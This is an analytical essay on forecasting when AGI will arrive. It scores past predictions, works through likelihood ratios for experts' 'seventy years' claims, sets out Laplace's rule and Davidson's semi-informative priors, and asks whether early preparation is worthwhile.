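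The *AI 2027* team calculated that at 75% of the scenario's pace, AI would be able to replace a leading company's programmers by the middle of 2027. Compared with Simon's record, that is a very good forecast, even allowing for the fact that the team graded its own work. But the early part of a scenario is the easiest to get right, because it mostly continues existing trends. The claims that made *AI 2027* famous, about what happens once AI takes over AI research, cannot be checked yet.

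The AI Futures Project's own dates moved later at the end of 2025 and have moved earlier since. Kokotajlo's median for full automation of coding moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in about three months (*Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026). METR then published its estimate that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as before. Five days later, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote that they all now expected a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027. They define this as roughly the point when a company would rather lose all its human researchers than go without AI ones. They also gave a 35 to 65% chance that AI able to do all white-collar work would exist before 2028.

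The update includes a forecast that failed. Lifland and colleagues took METR's figures to mean that AI was speeding up AI progress by a factor of 1.7, five months ahead of *AI 2027*. In August, even the most aggressive version of their model had put the chance of such a speed-up by November below 4%. Forecasters known for expecting rapid progress had apparently underestimated it. According to Zvi, METR's team hadn't expected a substantial acceleration either.

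Alternatively, when a measurement comes out at a value that was very unlikely under one's model, the measurement may be wrong. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) acknowledges that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations. In the August grading, the speed-up from AI was much further behind the scenario than most of the other measures, partly because the authors had lowered their estimate of how large it had been to begin with. In November they judged it to be ahead. Either the speed-up grew extraordinarily fast in those three months, or nobody can yet measure it well.

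Lifland and colleagues support the new date with several methods, most of which give dates between early 2027 and mid-2028. Several of the methods rely on METR's estimate or on Anthropic's data about its own work, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent. Zvi, who also expects rapid progress, put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%.

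At least these forecasts can be checked soon. If AI can't do all white-collar work by January 2028, the forecasters will lose some credibility, but not all of it, because they gave it a probability of 35 to 65%. The forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows AI down, so if governments or companies do, people will argue about whether the forecasts were wrong.

### Tests and general ability

The surprises in mathematics and coding do not establish that forecasters are also too pessimistic about AGI, and the history of chess is a reason for caution. Many early AI researchers believed that understanding great chess would mean understanding the core of human thought, and that the same principles would then apply to everything else. But Deep Blue won by examining about 200 million positions a second, and it was no closer to general intelligence than the programs it replaced. Anyone who had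 come to expect AGI sooner because of Deep Blue would have been mistaken.

Unlike Deep Blue, a single model today can do mathematics, write software and summarise a contract, so success on one test is better evidence about other abilities than it was in 1997. The main question behind METR's latest tests is how much better. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published on 20 November, reports new results. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the tests added longer and more open-ended tasks to the old ones. Some abilities were still improving exponentially, but the models did worse at tasks that needed judgement.

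In one task, models designed new tests of AI, none of which METR's researchers considered useful. In another, models were worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. The newest models, however, were "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, while models a year earlier had been clearly below it. The underlying difficulty is that companies can train models on millions of problems whose answers a computer can check, but have no such supply of problems for deciding which research project is worth a year's work.

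Data from inside the companies add a little evidence. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in March its agents completed 23% of real research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. By October they completed 46% of these, and 35% of tasks that would take four to eight hours. Their success rate on the longer tasks was now higher than it had been on the shorter ones in March, so the length of task they could complete 23% of the time had more than doubled in seven months. If that length had doubled every four months, as it does on METR's older tests, it would have increased by a factor of about 3.4.

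Ability at real work is also rising, from a lower level. Whether it is rising as fast as test scores depends on how reliable the work must be. Naam found that the length of tasks OpenAI's agents complete 80% of the time grew far more slowly between June and October than either *AI 2027* or METR's trend would predict. Results also vary by type of work. The agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, but only 25% of those that involved writing the software that runs finished models.

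A failed forecast about a test should change someone's AGI date only if the date depended on that forecast. Someone who thought AGI was seventy years away because machines wouldn't do original mathematics before 2050 can no longer give that reason. Someone whose reason was that machines lack judgement, or can't learn a job over several months, has much less cause to change their date. The superforecasters of 2022 were badly wrong about the Mathematical Olympiad, which is a reason to trust them less about AI in general, but it doesn't show what date they should have given for AGI.

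### Which long dates can be scored by now

Very few long-range forecasts about AI are both clear enough and old enough to score. Short-range forecasts can also be too vague to score. Mother Jones quotes Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher on OpenAI's board, as saying in November 2026 that there is a "reasonable chance" of a disaster within six months that kills very large numbers of people or overthrows the government. He gave a deadline but no probability, so if no such disaster happens by May 2027, both he and his critics will be able to say they were right.

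These are the main forecasts of ten years or more that can be scored:

| Forecast | Made in | Predicted wait | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simon: computer is chess champion | 1957 | 10 years | 40 years |
| Simon: machines can do any work | 1960 | 20 years | Not after 66 years |
| Shannon: little from neural networks | 1963 | 10 to 20 years | Nearly 50 years |
| Good: machine far beyond any person | 1970 | 14 to 34 years | Not after 56 years |
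| 1972 survey, 59% of respondents: human-level AI | 1972 | Up to 50 years | Not within 50 years |
| 1972 survey, 42% of respondents: human-level AI | 1972 | More than 50 years | Right so far |
| Hut: computer beats people at Go | 1997 | 100 years or more | 19 years |
| Coulom: computer beats the best at Go | 2014 | 10 years | Under 2 years |

Every failed forecast of general intelligence in the table gave too early a date, and both forecasts about Go were too late. A success rate calculated from only eight rows would be misleading, particularly since most of these forecasts are there because people found them striking enough to repeat.

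The table is also biased against seventy-year forecasts. AI began as a field at a summer workshop at Dartmouth College in 1956, so a seventy-year forecast made there would have come due only this year. Any such forecast made since then could have been proved wrong by now, if the ability arrived early, but not proved right. Hut's is the only one in the table, and it failed. If a hundred experts had each said in 1990 that a different ability was seventy years away, and 95 of them were exactly right, we could know today only about the five who were wrong.

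Forecasts of AGI within ten years can publicly fail many times, but AGI can arrive only once. Even a forecaster who gives the right probability each decade could therefore see several decades in a row pass without AGI. We would expect a long series of early dates to have passed without AGI whether it was about to arrive or still a century away.

The most often cited long-range forecasts are still far from being tested. Brooks's prediction about a robot with a six-year-old's understanding runs until 2050, and the 2016 survey's median date for HLMI is 2061. As a group, the survey's respondents also gave HLMI a 10% chance of arriving by 2025. It didn't arrive, but they had put the chance of that at 90%, so the result is almost no evidence about whether 2061 was a good estimate.

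## How much should an expert's "seventy years" change one's own estimate?

Nobody can check an expert's seventy-year forecast in time to use it, so the listener has to decide now how much to trust it. It is evidence only to the extent that experts would say "seventy years" less often if human-level AI were near. If they would say it equally often either way, hearing it should not change the listener's estimate, however distinguished the expert.

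Statisticians measure the strength of such evidence with a likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the evidence is if one hypothesis is true than if its rival is. Call AGI "near" if it will arrive within ten years and "far" if it will take longer or never come. The ratio is then

P(expert says "seventy" if AGI is near) ÷ P(expert says "seventy" if AGI is far).

To use the ratio, the listener divides their own probability of "near" by their probability of "far" to get odds, then multiplies those odds by the ratio.

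### An invented example

In an invented example, a listener gives AGI a 30% chance of arriving within ten years, so the odds are 0.3 ÷ 0.7, or about 0.43. The chance that an expert says "seventy years" is 20% if AGI will arrive within ten years and 30% if it won't. Hearing an expert say it therefore multiplies the listener's odds by 0.2 ÷ 0.3, or two-thirds, which lowers them to about 0.29 and the probability to about 22%.

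Suppose instead that the experts are better at telling the two cases apart, and say "seventy years" with a probability of 0.05 if AGI is near and 0.5 if it is far. The ratio is then 0.1, and hearing "seventy years" from one of them lowers the estimate from 30% to 4%.

Answers other than "seventy years" are also evidence. If one of the better experts gives such an answer, the listener's estimate should rise from 30% to 45%. If one of the weaker experts does, it should rise only to 33%. Someone who ignores every expert with an early date therefore can't consistently treat "seventy years" as strong evidence.

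For real experts, the data supply only one of the two probabilities needed for a likelihood ratio. In the MIRI collection, about 22% of the public statements with dates put AI more than 75 years away. Those statements were made more than ten years ago and AGI still hasn't arrived, so AGI was far away at the time. The probability of such a statement when AGI is far is therefore very roughly one in five. Nobody can measure the probability when AGI is near until it has arrived, so any real likelihood ratio has to be partly a guess.

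### Ten experts who agree

If ten of the weaker experts independently say "seventy years", the listener multiplies the odds by two-thirds ten times, and the estimate falls from 30% to below 1%. If nine of them are only repeating the tenth, the listener should count them as one opinion and stay at 22%.

| Independent experts who say "seventy" | Chance of AGI within ten years |
|---|---|
| 0 | 30% |
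| 1 | 22% |
| 2 | 16% |
| 5 | 5% |
| 10 | 0.7% |

Even a slight suspicion of copying makes a big difference. Suppose there is a 1% chance that all ten experts are repeating one colleague, and that they are otherwise independent. When all ten say "seventy", the listener should still end up at about 22%. Even if AGI is far, the chance that ten independent experts all say "seventy" is 0.3^10, or about one in 170,000, so their agreement is much more likely to come from copying.

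Experts can also make the same mistake without copying one another. AI researchers read the same papers, use the same tools and go to the same conferences. If something in that shared experience makes AGI seem further off than it is, it will mislead most of them. Estimates from ten researchers are probably better evidence than an estimate from one, but much weaker evidence than estimates from ten people whose errors have separate causes. An economist and a machine-learning researcher who reached similar dates by different methods would be more persuasive than two colleagues from one laboratory who agreed.

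The experts a speaker leaves out also matter. Suppose forty independent experts of the weaker kind gave their views and ten said "seventy years". A listener who heard only about those ten would lower their estimate to 0.7%. But each of the other thirty raises the odds by a factor of 0.8 ÷ 0.7, so counting all forty gives 29%, almost exactly the listener's starting estimate.

### The forecast that is always twenty more rolls

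Yudkowsky thinks the ratio is close to one, although he doesn't put it in those terms. In his view, people who say "fifty years" mostly mean "I don't see how to do this", which feels the same whether the invention is fifty years away or two. He doesn't claim that inventions arrive soon after people say this, since people also said that powered flight was decades away when it really was. He also suspects that enthusiasts announcing a breakthrough sounded much the same in every decade, in which case early dates are equally poor evidence.

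If he is right, a listener who starts at 30% should stay there. It would be a mistake to go higher by taking Wilbur Wright's story as evidence that "fifty years" means success is near.

The ratio probably isn't the same for every expert. Yudkowsky says that three months before the first nuclear reactor worked, Fermi no longer thought nuclear energy was decades away, because he was in charge of the project and could see how to do it. "Seventy years" from someone with a full view of the leading AI project would therefore be good evidence that AGI won't arrive in the next few months. It would be weaker evidence about the next ten years, and the same words from an outsider might be weak evidence about both.

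A reader of Yudkowsky's essay replied with the example of someone rolling a twenty-sided die until a 1 appears. This takes twenty rolls on average. If the 1 hasn't appeared yet, the average wait is still twenty more rolls, and this remains the correct forecast just before the roll that produces the 1. The person rolling can know from the start that the last forecast will be far too long, but can't correct it because they can't tell beforehand which roll will produce the 1.

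The example shows that a forecaster can say "fifty years" two years before an invention and still have reasoned perfectly, so stories like Wilbur Wright's don't prove that experts are bad at forecasting. But it also supports Yudkowsky's practical point, because the forecast is "twenty more rolls" every time. Someone who already knows the die's odds learns nothing from that forecast about whether the 1 is about to appear, and the likelihood ratio is exactly one.

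The forecast is much more useful to someone who hasn't seen the die. If a listener thinks the die is equally likely to have 10 sides or 100, the chance of a 1 within ten rolls is about 37%. Then someone who has looked at the die says that a 1 will take a hundred more rolls on average. The listener's estimate falls to just under 10%, a likelihood ratio of about 0.18, even though the speaker doesn't know which roll will produce the 1. In the same way, AI experts could know something about the yearly chance of success without being able to predict when a breakthrough will come. But nobody has been able to inspect the yearly chance of AGI the way the speaker inspected the die.

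An estimate of "twenty more rolls" also leaves open the possibility of a 1 much sooner. With a twenty-sided die, a listener who heard "twenty" and left the room for the next ten rolls would have a 40% chance of missing a 1.

Unlike rolls of dice, discoveries in research accumulate, so experts should notice at least some of the progress towards AGI. They do seem to be responding to something, since dates of seventy years or more were common in Martin Ford's 2018 interviews, while the prominent sceptics of 2026 mostly argue about the next few years. If AGI arrives within ten years, forecasts of seventy years will have become rarer as AGI approached, and the ratio will turn out to have been below one. If AGI is still many decades away, many experts have moved their dates for bad reasons, which would make their early dates poor evidence too.

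### When expert judgement deserves trust

Psychologists have studied which tasks experts are good at, and Armstrong and Sotala applied their findings to predictions of when AI will arrive. Experts tend to do well when a problem is fairly predictable, when they face it repeatedly, when they can break it into parts, and above all when they soon find out whether they were right. A weather forecaster who gives a 30% chance of rain tomorrow will know by tomorrow night whether it rained, and will make hundreds of similar forecasts each year.

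| Experts do better when | Is this true of dates for AGI? |
|---|---|
| They get quick feedback | No, nobody has had any about AGI itself |
| The task repeats | No, AGI can arrive for the first time only once |
| They can analyse the problem objectively | Only in part |
| They can break the problem into parts | Yes, but many forecasters don't |
| People expect some errors | Yes |

Armstrong and Sotala found only one clear point in AI forecasters' favour, which was that people expect them to make errors. AI researchers still have expertise. They get constant feedback on whether a training method works, and their forecasts of narrow milestones over about five years were reasonable on the whole. So a researcher's claim that a particular method won't fold laundry by next year deserves more trust than the same researcher's claim that AGI is seventy years away.

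Experts can make their long forecasts more trustworthy by breaking the problem into parts, practising on related questions that resolve soon, and publishing predictions about the steps along the way. They can also write down their criteria and turn them into a simple model. Researchers have often found that such models do better than the experts who supplied the criteria.

The kind of work left also matters. Armstrong and Sotala distinguish insight from "grind", which is progress that comes from a lot of money and labour. Project managers can usually estimate fairly well how long grind will take, as long as they aren't doing the work themselves. Insight is much harder to forecast. Their example was the Riemann hypothesis, which mathematicians had been trying to prove since 1859. Its age suggested in 2012 that a proof probably wasn't close, but Armstrong and Sotala wouldn't have trusted a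 date without a very wide range around it. AGI may be even harder to date, because nobody knows which insights it needs, while mathematicians at least knew what they had to prove.

Disagreement among experts is another reason to give a single expert's answer less weight. If two people with the same training and experience reach opposite conclusions, their training can't have produced those conclusions. The researchers in the 2023 AI Impacts survey were all looking at the same field in the same year, yet their answers about full automation of labour mostly ranged from 20 to 200 years. Most of that variation therefore had nothing to do with how close AI really was, so a single answer of seventy probably has a likelihood ratio close to one.

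The best an expert can do is give reasons that other people can check. For predictions by non-experts, Armstrong and Sotala suggest asking whether the argument would be as convincing if it came from the Archbishop of Canterbury, Warren Buffett or the Unabomber. Experts have so few advantages on this subject that the same test seems fair for them. If an expert says that AGI is seventy years away because AI systems can't learn a job over several months, the listener can check how fast systems are improving at that. But a listener who has already lowered an estimate because of the argument shouldn't lower it much further because an expert made it.

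### Where the starting probability comes from

The 30% starting estimate in the invented example was arbitrary, and a listener who starts with a different estimate will end with a different one. One way to choose a starting estimate is to use base rates. In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a report for Open Philanthropy, Davidson (2021) imagines a person who went into isolation in 1956, when AI research began. Each year this person learns only how much effort has gone into AI and that nobody has built AGI, which Davidson defines as programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human at no greater cost. He then asks what such a person should have believed by 2021.

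The simplest answer uses the rule of succession, which comes from the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace. He asked how confident someone should be that the sun will rise tomorrow if they know only that it has risen on each of the last *N* days. His answer was (*N* + 1) ÷ (*N* + 2). This is the same as adding two imaginary days to the record, one with a sunrise and one without, so that three sunrises in a row don't make anyone certain of a fourth.

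For AGI, the rule treats each year as an attempt with the same unknown chance of success. After *N* failed years, the chance of another *k* years without AGI is

(*N* + 1) ÷ (*N* + 1 + *k*).

Davidson counted 64 failed years up to the start of 2020, which gave a 20% chance of AGI by 2036. There have now been 70, so the rule gives a 12% chance within ten years and a 50% chance within 71 years.

Laplace's rule therefore currently gives an estimate of about seventy years, based only on the age of the field. Anyone can work this out without asking an expert. If an expert reasons roughly that people have tried for seventy years and might need another seventy, the expert's statement adds nothing for a listener who has already taken the failed years into account.

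The rule has serious faults, however. Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022) points out that in 1956 the rule would have given AGI a 50% chance of arriving in the first year of research and a 91% chance within ten. Its estimate also depends on the length of an attempt, which is arbitrary. With attempts of two years instead of one, the chance within the first ten years would have been 83%, and with attempts of one month it would have been 99%.

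### Davidson's priors

Davidson keeps the rule's structure but replaces the 50% chance of success in the first year with a more realistic figure. If the chance in the first year is 1 in *M*, then on his preferred settings, *n* failed years reduce it to 1 in (*M* + *n*). Someone who never expected quick success should therefore revise their estimate less after failures. For example, after ten dry days in an unfamiliar country, a visitor who initially put the daily chance of rain at 1 in 2 should lower it to 1 in 12, while one who started at 1 in 50 should lower it only to 1 in 60.

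To choose the starting figure for AGI, he looked at four reference classes:

- Scientific fields have often achieved ambitious goals that they set themselves. His 11 examples took a median of 75 years. The list contains only successes, so he allowed for that and estimated 1 in 300 per year.
- Unsolved mathematical conjectures have about a 1 in 170 chance of being solved in a given year, according to data from AI Impacts. He thought this class the least informative.
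- Technologies that transform work and society are very rare. If there have been two so far, the figure for AGI should be below about 1 in 130.
- Scientists in 2020 were trying to build several other technologies that might transform society. The same method shouldn't predict that an absurd number of them will succeed, which suggests a figure below 1 in 100, or perhaps 1 in 300.

He settled on 1 in 300, with a range from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100, and called all of these arguments fairly weak. (Epoch AI mistakenly gives this figure as 4%.) He also tried measuring attempts by the amount of research or computing power instead of calendar time. Both were growing quickly, so the years up to 2036 would contain many more attempts than the same number of earlier years.

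| What counts as one attempt | AGI by 2036: low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| One calendar year | 1% | 4% | 9% |
| 1% more total years of work by AI researchers | 2% | 8% | 15% |
| 1% more computing power for the largest AI system | 2% | 15% | 22% |

Davidson combined these, allowed a 10% starting chance that AGI is impossible, and estimated an 8% chance of AGI by 2036 and a 20% chance by 2100. With other plausible inputs, the 2036 estimate ranged from 1% to 18%.

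Davidson's 20% chance of AGI by 2100 is a longer forecast than "seventy years". Someone who accepted it would think AGI four times as likely to come after 2100, or never, as to come before, but would still have given it about a one in twelve chance of arriving within 16 years. Davidson also found that the decades of failure can't justify putting the chance of AGI by 2036 much below 5%, unless one believes that AGI looked likely to take hundreds or thousands of years even before research began.

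Starting the count in 1956 gives a 4.2% probability of human-level AI by 2036. Starting in 5000 BC, on the grounds that people have always wanted to automate their work, lowers this to 0.2% if every year counts equally. But technology hardly changed in most of those years, and when Davidson weighted each year by economic growth, the probability rose to 2.7%. This answers much of the objection that superintelligence could arrive in any of a great many decades.

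### What the priors leave out

The method deliberately ignores how close AI systems are to AGI, which Davidson admits may be the most important evidence. He thought this made his figures for the next few years too high, since the systems of 2020 were so far from AGI. By late 2026 the omission probably makes such figures too low, because the person in isolation still wouldn't know that AI systems had reached gold-medal scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

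He also assumes that every attempt has the same chance of success. When he tested versions in which researchers must complete several steps in order, the results after a few decades were within a factor of two of the simple version's. That is reassuring, though he tried only a few such versions.

Critics have objected to more basic parts of the method. A commenter on *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* argued that AGI development has no clear "first trial", so giving it a probability is useless. The economist Robin Hanson, in his *Review of “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2020), worried that the model leaves out too many important details. If AGI is likely in one particular period and unlikely before it, a model that spreads the chance more evenly would be most wrong about the earliest years. Hanson would trust the model more for a median than for a small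 chance of early arrival, such as the 8%.

Two philosophers who reviewed a draft thought its final figure of 7.3% was much too precise for such vague inputs. Another reviewer called the report the most serious attempt at the question he had seen, but said he wouldn't bet money on its conclusions. He wanted it to give several probabilities, with a degree of confidence in each, because averaging them into one hides how unsure everybody is.

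A comment on *Report on semi-informative priors for AI timelines* objected from the other side, arguing that anyone now interested in the timing of AI should expect AGI fairly soon. If the number of interested people keeps doubling until AGI arrives, about half of all such people will live during the last doubling. But the argument gives the same answer after every doubling, much as the die always needs twenty more rolls, so it can't show that the current doubling is the last.

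These criticisms make 8% hard to defend as an exact figure, but they are weaker objections to the finding that a long record of failure is compatible with a real chance of success in the next decade or two.

The starting probability often matters as much as the expert. This table applies the two invented ratios to three starting probabilities. The lowest is the probability Laplace's rule gives today for the next ten years.

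| Starting chance of AGI within ten years | After "seventy" from a weaker expert | After "seventy" from a better expert |
|---|---|---|
| 12% | 8% | 1% |
| 30% | 22% | 4% |
| 60% | 50% | 13% |

Evidence about what AI can do enters the calculation the same way. If someone starting at 12% thinks recent progress in mathematics and software is three times as likely if AGI is near as if it is far, the estimate rises to 29%. The factor of three is invented too, and the history of chess is a reason not to make it very large. But even a modest factor like this changes the estimate more than a weaker expert's "seventy years" does.

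### From a distant date to doing nothing

A listener who accepts the date still has to decide what to do about it. Yudkowsky borrows an example from Stuart Russell, a computer scientist and co-author of a leading AI textbook. If astronomers picked up radio signals and saw a spaceship that would land in thirty years, people would start thinking about it today despite the long wait.

The comparison isn't exact. One reader of Yudkowsky's essay objected that people could see the spaceship, whereas nobody can be sure that AGI will ever arrive. That makes AGI less pressing than the aliens. But the aliens arrive on a fixed schedule, so people who knew they couldn't land for thirty years could safely put off preparing for a short while. AGI with a median arrival time of seventy years still has about a one in eleven chance of arriving within ten years, if the yearly chance is constant.

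Whether to prepare depends on the stakes as well as the probability. Suppose that preparing now wastes 1 unit of effort if AGI is far off and brings a net benefit of 2 units if it is near. Preparing is worthwhile on average only if the chance that AGI is near is above one in three. If the benefit is 9 units, the threshold falls to one in ten. In the invented example, the weaker expert lowers the listener's estimate from 30% to 22%, which doesn't change the decision at either threshold. The better expert lowers the estimate to 4%, so preparing is no longer worthwhile even if the benefit is 9 units.

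The reviewer who disliked single probabilities would also use a more cautious rule, and Davidson replied with an example of how it might work. Suppose four of five equally credible models imply that AGI is far and one implies that it is near. If preparing has a benefit of 2, averaging the models favors not preparing. But someone who doesn't prepare could regret losing 2 units, while someone who does could regret losing only 1, so someone who wants to minimize their worst possible regret would prepare. The weakness of such a rule is that one alarming model can determine the decision, so the result depends heavily on which models count as credible.

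The best argument for waiting is that people will know more later. People who worked on AI safety before 2017 did not know about the transformer, and some of their work has little to do with today's systems. The resources might also do more good elsewhere in the meantime. Yudkowsky agrees that researchers will understand some things better in future, but he and Constantin both thought useful work was already possible in 2017.

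How long people can safely wait depends on how long preparation takes. Suppose preparation takes twenty years, and AGI has a constant yearly chance of arriving, with a median of seventy years from now. If people start now, there is an 18% chance that AGI arrives before they finish. If they start in ten years, the chance is 26%. Waiting ten years therefore raises the risk unless what people learn in that time shortens the work by at least ten years. That could happen, but anyone who recommends waiting should explain why they expect it.

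Some people would rather wait for a sign that AGI is close. This works only if the sign comes early enough, and Yudkowsky doubts it will. He also doubts that people who put things off will start when the time comes. In the early years of what became MIRI, he noticed that people who planned to donate "next year" were often still planning to donate "next year" a year later. He would ask anyone who intends to work on AI safety later to spend a couple of hours every six months writing down the best plan they can think of, and to publish it even if it isn't good enough.

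A serious plan to wait for a sign that human-level AI is near would specify the sign, estimate how many years would remain once it appeared, and list the work that should begin only then. Yudkowsky wrote in 2017 that nobody had convincingly done this.
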